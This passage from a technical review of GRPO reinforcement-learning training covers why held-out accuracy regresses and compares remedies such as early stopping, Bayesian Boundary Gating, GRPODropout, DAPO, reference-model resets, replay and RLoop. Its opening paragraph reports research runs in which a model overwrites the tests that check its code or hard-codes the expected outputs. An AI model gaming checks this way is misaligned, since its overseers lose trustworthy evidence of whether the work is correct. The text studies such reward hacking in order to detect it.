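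Two other projects provide GRPO or RLVR runs with known reward faults. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks the true reward separately from the training reward, so researchers can see when they diverge. *SimHack* (2026) records GRPO runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one set of 992 problems, the model can overwrite the tests that check its program. In another set of 950, it can see example tests and write a program that just returns the expected outputs. The researchers plan to release these records, which cover 31 settings for the first loophole and 20 runs for the second. The records could help identify which signals give early warning of a faulty reward. Testing the signals on memorisation and drift would require similar runs in which researchers control how often each problem repeats and how far the policy can move.

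## What prevents or reverses the regression?

A remedy helps only if it acts on the cause of the regression. Training with a strict verifier keeps answers in the position the test checks, and fine-tuning on reasoning traces before GRPO can delay memorisation. Higher-precision arithmetic reduces the mismatch between sampling and training software, low-rank adapters limit drift, and entropy bonuses help preserve variety. The remaining remedies change when training stops, which rollouts the model learns from, or where the next stretch of training starts. Most of the evidence for them compares final scores, which can show that one method ended higher than another but not that it stopped a decline.

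### Stopping early and going back

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints, test them on held-out problems and keep the best one. This works whatever the cause, provided the held-out test is sound. In the run Zeng and colleagues describe, keeping the checkpoint from the AIME peak near step 300 would have avoided the decline.

The main drawback is the extra computation needed for testing. Khatri and colleagues generated 16,000 held-out answers every 100 steps. At 768 training answers per update, that increases the number of answers a run generates by about a fifth. Stopping too soon can also miss later gains, since one of Jayadas and colleagues' runs kept improving well after step 180. A common precaution is to continue until several tests in a row produce no new best score, then go back to the best checkpoint.

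The best checkpoint's score is partly luck, so its final score has to come from problems that weren't used to choose it. A team needs three separate sets: training problems, validation problems for choosing the checkpoint, and test problems used only to score the chosen checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of early stopping in their 20-pass training on MATH. The first four rows of this table show the starting model and three checkpoints from a run with W-RF, a method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The last two rows show remedies described below. Each cell gives Pass@1 and Pass@256 in percent.

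| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| 10 passes | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 |
| 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| 20 passes, skipping mostly solved problems | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
| 20 passes, Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

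Stopping after five passes instead of 20 lowered Pass@1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points and raised Pass@256 by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Pass@1 was still rising slowly, so there was no single-try regression to prevent, and the better stopping point depends on whether users will sample one answer or many. The comparison may be slightly unfair to early stopping because the learning rate followed a schedule planned for 20 passes, and a run planned for five would have lowered it sooner.

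Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose a stopping rule that needs no held-out test. It compares the latest gain in training reward with the total gain so far:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{t-k}]}{\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_1]}\le\delta$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, k is the length of the window and δ is a threshold. If the average reward has risen from 0.20 to 0.60, with 0.01 of that rise in the last window, the ratio is 2.5%, so training would stop if δ were 5%.

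One study trained four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with low-rank adapters. In all four, the reward rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The study puts the start of the plateau about a fifth of the way through training, after 70% to 80% of the reward gain, but recommends stopping at 70% to 80% of a full pass through the data. That would take nearly four times as much training as stopping where the plateau begins.

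Ghosh and colleagues report only training rewards, so their results don't show how stopping affects held-out accuracy. The rule can miss a held-out regression because it tracks training reward, which may still be rising, as it was in Zeng's run. It can also stop a run too early, since Wang and colleagues' one-problem run kept improving on benchmarks long after its training accuracy had levelled off.

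### Training less on problems the model already solves

Chen and colleagues designed Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) to prevent the loss of Pass@k. It weights each problem according to how much a higher success rate would raise its Pass@k. For a success rate p, this is the slope of Pass@k, k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is large when p is close to zero and almost zero once the model solves the problem regularly.

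Training doesn't reveal p, only the number of correct rollouts, m, out of eight. BBG therefore treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand and averages the slope over the values that remain plausible after seeing the rollouts:

$$u(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[k(1-p)^{k-1}\mid m\text{ of }8\text{ correct}\big]$$

With k at 16, the weight is 6.00 for a problem with no correct rollouts, 2.09 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. BBG skips problems with four or more correct rollouts. All-wrong groups, which ordinary GRPO ignores, therefore get the most weight. BBG can learn from them because it scores each wrong answer −1 without subtracting the group's average.

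BBG was the only trained method in the comparison whose Pass@256 matched or exceeded the starting model's on every benchmark. On AIME 2025, Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. But BBG's single-try accuracy (Pass@1) was lower than ordinary GRPO's by 1.9 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 points on OlympiadBench. These are single runs, and the paper gives two sets of scores for W-RF that differ by up to a point, so differences of less than a point mean little.

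BBG may also need more sampling. The model has to attempt a problem eight times before the software can skip it, and each update needs 512 problems that pass the filter. Skipping problems with at least six correct rollouts is simpler and preserved most of Pass@256, but it lowered Pass@1 by 2.9 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on MinervaMath compared with the full W-RF run. Khatri and colleagues' 90% cutoff for dropping problems is a milder version of this rule.

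### Dropping correct answers that were already likely

A method can also skip individual rollouts instead of whole problems. Reinforcing a correct answer that the model was already likely to write teaches it little and reduces entropy. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, estimate each rollout's effect on entropy as

$$h_i=\frac{A_i}{G}\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

where s_i is the rollout's average negative log-probability per token and s̄ is the group's average. Suppose s̄ is 0.5 in the earlier group of eight, where a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73. A correct answer with an s of 0.3 was more likely than average, and its h is −0.043. One with an s of 0.7 has an h of +0.043. The method removes rollouts with the most negative values until the estimated entropy would no longer fall, then puts back any wrong answers it removed. In the 4-billion-parameter run, an average of 7.03 of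 the eight rollouts remained in groups with mixed rewards.

Removing one of the group's two correct answers makes the remaining advantages add up to −1.73 instead of zero. Training would then mostly lower the probability of answers the model had sampled and raise the probability of everything else, good or bad. The method corrects this by subtracting a weighted average of the remaining advantages from each of them, giving more probable answers more weight. With a plain average, the correct answer's advantage would be +1.98 and each wrong answer's would be −0.33.

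Without this correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score across ten benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge fell to 16.0, compared with 63.0 for ordinary GRPO.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | KL-Cov | GRPODropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

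GRPODropout beat GRPO by an average of 1.55 points with the same number of sampled rollouts. Most of that gain came from the middle-sized model, whose Pass@32 on four competition benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 75.2%. KL-Cov did about equally well overall, so the evidence supports limiting entropy loss more than it supports using GRPODropout to do so.

The benefit also depends on details that would be hard to choose in advance. With a plain average in the correction, the smallest model scored 52.2, below its score with ordinary GRPO. Clip-Cov scored 66.0 on the middle-sized model but 45.0 on the smallest, below that model's score without training.

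### DAPO's changes, added one after another

*DAPO* presents the best-known set of fixes to GRPO. It adds them one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, to the training recipe for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, and measures accuracy on AIME 2024 with 32 answers per problem.

| Recipe | What changes | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30 |
| + Overlong filtering | Truncated answers no longer affect the update | 36 |
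| + Clip-Higher | The upper clip limit rises from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | A penalty grows over the last 4,096 of 20,480 tokens | 41 |
| + Token-level loss | Every token gets equal weight, whatever the answer's length | 42 |
| + Dynamic sampling | New groups replace those that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Each step's gain depends on which changes were already in the recipe, so the eight points from dynamic sampling and the two from Clip-Higher can't be read as separate effects. Suppose two changes fix the same fault, and either one alone would raise accuracy from 30% to 36%, while both together would raise it to 37%. The change added first would seem to add six points, and the second only one. Overlong filtering and the length penalty both deal with answers near the token limit, so their gains could easily overlap in this way. Measuring a change's separate effect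 requires adding it alone to plain GRPO or removing it alone from the full recipe.

The smaller steps could also be due to chance. With 960 answers, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 2.3 points from sampling, not counting differences between training runs.

Dynamic sampling needs more rollouts per update, but *DAPO* reports little change in total training time. The model reached the same accuracy in fewer steps, and generating extra rollouts adds little time when the longest ones already determine how long a batch takes.

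*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these changes separately. It used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a simpler training method than GRPO. Clip-Higher had little effect on the entropy of base models and sometimes lowered their accuracy. In the tuned models, it slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. The best upper clipping limit was 0.32, the highest value tried, for the smaller tuned model and 0.28 for the larger one. Token-level loss helped the base model, but averaging the loss within each answer usually worked better for the tuned one.

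Overlong filtering helped when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000. At the higher limit, many truncated answers were endless repetition, so filtering them out preserved little useful reasoning. Filtering did make answers longer at that limit, as the incentives would predict. But Liu and colleagues found that it also reduced the share of truncated answers that repeated themselves without ending, so their runs don't support the concern that filtering encourages endless answers.

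Other teams have seen much smaller gains from the full DAPO recipe. In Deng's comparison, it stayed within about half a point of GRPO at all three model sizes. In mathematics runs by Park and Chang, it averaged 34.1%, compared with 33.6% for GRPO, and sampled a third more rollouts. Part of the original 20-point improvement may therefore reflect a weak starting recipe. DAPO also doesn't reliably prevent a held-out regression, since Zeng and colleagues saw AIME accuracy decline in a run that used it.

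### Moving the reference model

A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, and can dominate the updates. In very long training runs, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's record of past gradients. The penalty then starts again from zero, so the model can keep improving.

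A simple calculation shows how much freedom this gives. If training maximises the reward r minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(o\mid q)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{r/\beta}$$

Resetting the reference model to the current policy after each phase limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it can eventually move. If each phase reaches the optimum of its KL-penalised objective, it multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), up to normalisation, so after i phases the policy is proportional to the original model times e^(ir/β). A single phase with β divided by i has the same optimum, so ten phases allow as much total movement as one phase with a penalty one tenth as strong.

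*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether resetting the reference model helps only by weakening the penalty. Its comparison run kept the original reference model but used β/i in phase i, which has the same theoretical optimum as resetting. This run did better than one with a constant β, but worse than resets. The paper attributes the difference to resets keeping the policy near answers that the learned reward model scored well in the previous phase. That explanation may not apply to mathematics problems with an exact verifier, so the result is only indirect evidence for using resets in GRPO.

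Resetting the reference model can also help when the reward itself encourages harmful behaviour. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, which can teach a model to stop early and forget how to reason. Its KL penalty uses a regularly refreshed reference model so that responses shorten gradually. The discount that favours shorter reasoning applies only to the reasoning itself. Applying it to the whole response lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 points, because the model sometimes dropped the formatting tags or cut zeros from long numbers.

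Resetting the reference model can make a regression harder to reverse. If the policy has already learned a harmful behaviour, such as rounding every answer, the reset copies it into the reference model, and the KL penalty then penalises the policy for moving away from it. Resetting only to a checkpoint that has passed a held-out test would be safer. Resets also make the logged KL harder to interpret, since it drops to zero each time even if the policy is far from the original model. Measuring the distance from the original model separately avoids this.

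### Reusing old rollouts

Replay trains the model again on stored rollouts to save sampling time, but careless replay can cause the damage that the other remedies try to prevent. Park and Chang tested this by adding stored groups to ordinary GRPO updates. One version always reused groups from the previous step. Their own method, Headroom-Drift Replay, first ranks stored groups by "headroom", which is how far their token probabilities could still move in the useful direction. A token with probability 0.9 has a headroom of 0.1 in a correct answer and 0.9 in a wrong one. The method then rejects groups whose token probabilities under the policy have changed too much since sampling.

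The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Fresh rollouts | Single try | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.84 million | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| GRPO, more rollouts | 2.76 million | 33.4 | 55.6 |
| GRPO + latest groups again | 1.84 million | 31.2 | 41.7 |
| GRPO + controlled replay | 1.84 million | 35.3 | 55.7 |

Repeating the latest groups lowered the best-of-32 score by 13 points, which is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that more updates per batch lower Pass@64. Controlled replay avoided the loss and slightly improved single-try accuracy. It used the same number of fresh rollouts as GRPO, but each update also included stored ones.

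For search agents, however, most of the benefit came from reusing rollouts at all. Single-try accuracy was 32.0% with GRPO, 35.5% with simple replay and 35.8% with controlled replay. A step with controlled replay took 166 seconds on average, compared with 197 for GRPO with 1.5 times as many fresh rollouts. Controlled replay needs a suitable drift limit. In a short trial of three settings, the software accepted 6%, 40% and 94% of the groups it checked, and only the middle setting both filtered selectively and kept training stable.

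### Restarting from a fine-tuned model

RLoop, by Zeng and colleagues, is more drastic. In each phase, it trains with DAPO for 200 steps and saves the rollouts. It then discards the trained weights, goes back to the model from the start of the phase and fine-tunes it on correct rollouts for problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time. The fine-tuned model starts the next phase. This removes any drift in the discarded weights, unless it also shows in the text of the saved solutions.

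They compared three such cycles with 600 steps of plain training. The fine-tuning took little computing time, so the budgets were close to equal.

| Average over four benchmarks | Starting model | Plain training | RLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single try | 16.8 | 31.5 | 34.4 |
| Pass@32 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 55.7 |

The plain run's scores come from its best AIME checkpoint, so RLoop improves on early stopping, not just on a run left to decline. But AIME was also one of the four benchmarks and showed the largest single-try gain, from 31.0% to 37.6%. Without it, the average single-try gain shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.6, while the Pass@32 gain is still 6.6 points, so RLoop's clearest benefit is more varied solutions.

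The curves during training are more direct evidence against a regression. RLoop reached new highs in each later cycle, while plain training declined. Forgetting was about as common within a 200-step phase as in plain training, but much less common between phases. The gradient norm also stayed below 0.3 instead of exploding.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of restarting from that of fine-tuning on hard problems. A useful control would restart and fine-tune on a random sample of correct rollouts. Selecting rare successes is also risky, because a correct answer is more likely to be a lucky guess when the model nearly always gets the problem wrong. DAPO's problems have whole-number answers, which are easier to guess, and RLoop checks only the final answer before fine-tuning the model on the reasoning.

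### Which comparisons were fair, and on which models?

| Remedy | What the comparison held equal | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when reward levels off | No held-out comparison | Llama and Qwen2.5, 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | Training steps, but not necessarily sampling | Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the main results |
| GRPODropout | Sampled rollouts | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion |
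| DAPO's changes in sequence | Not sampling, which rose at the last step | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Controlled replay | Fresh rollouts, but not rollouts per update | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the largest search test |
| RLoop | Reinforcement learning steps | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |

RLoop and GRPODropout came closest to having equal budgets. Only the stopping rule has results for both Llama and Qwen, but it has no held-out scores. The evidence for BBG and RLoop comes mainly from one Qwen mathematics model, which is especially concerning because there are signs that this model has memorised benchmark problems.

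Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which soon declined in most of Wang and colleagues' runs, would be a harder test. If a remedy kept that model improving on held-out problems, that would be much stronger evidence for the remedy than a further gain on Qwen2.5-Math.
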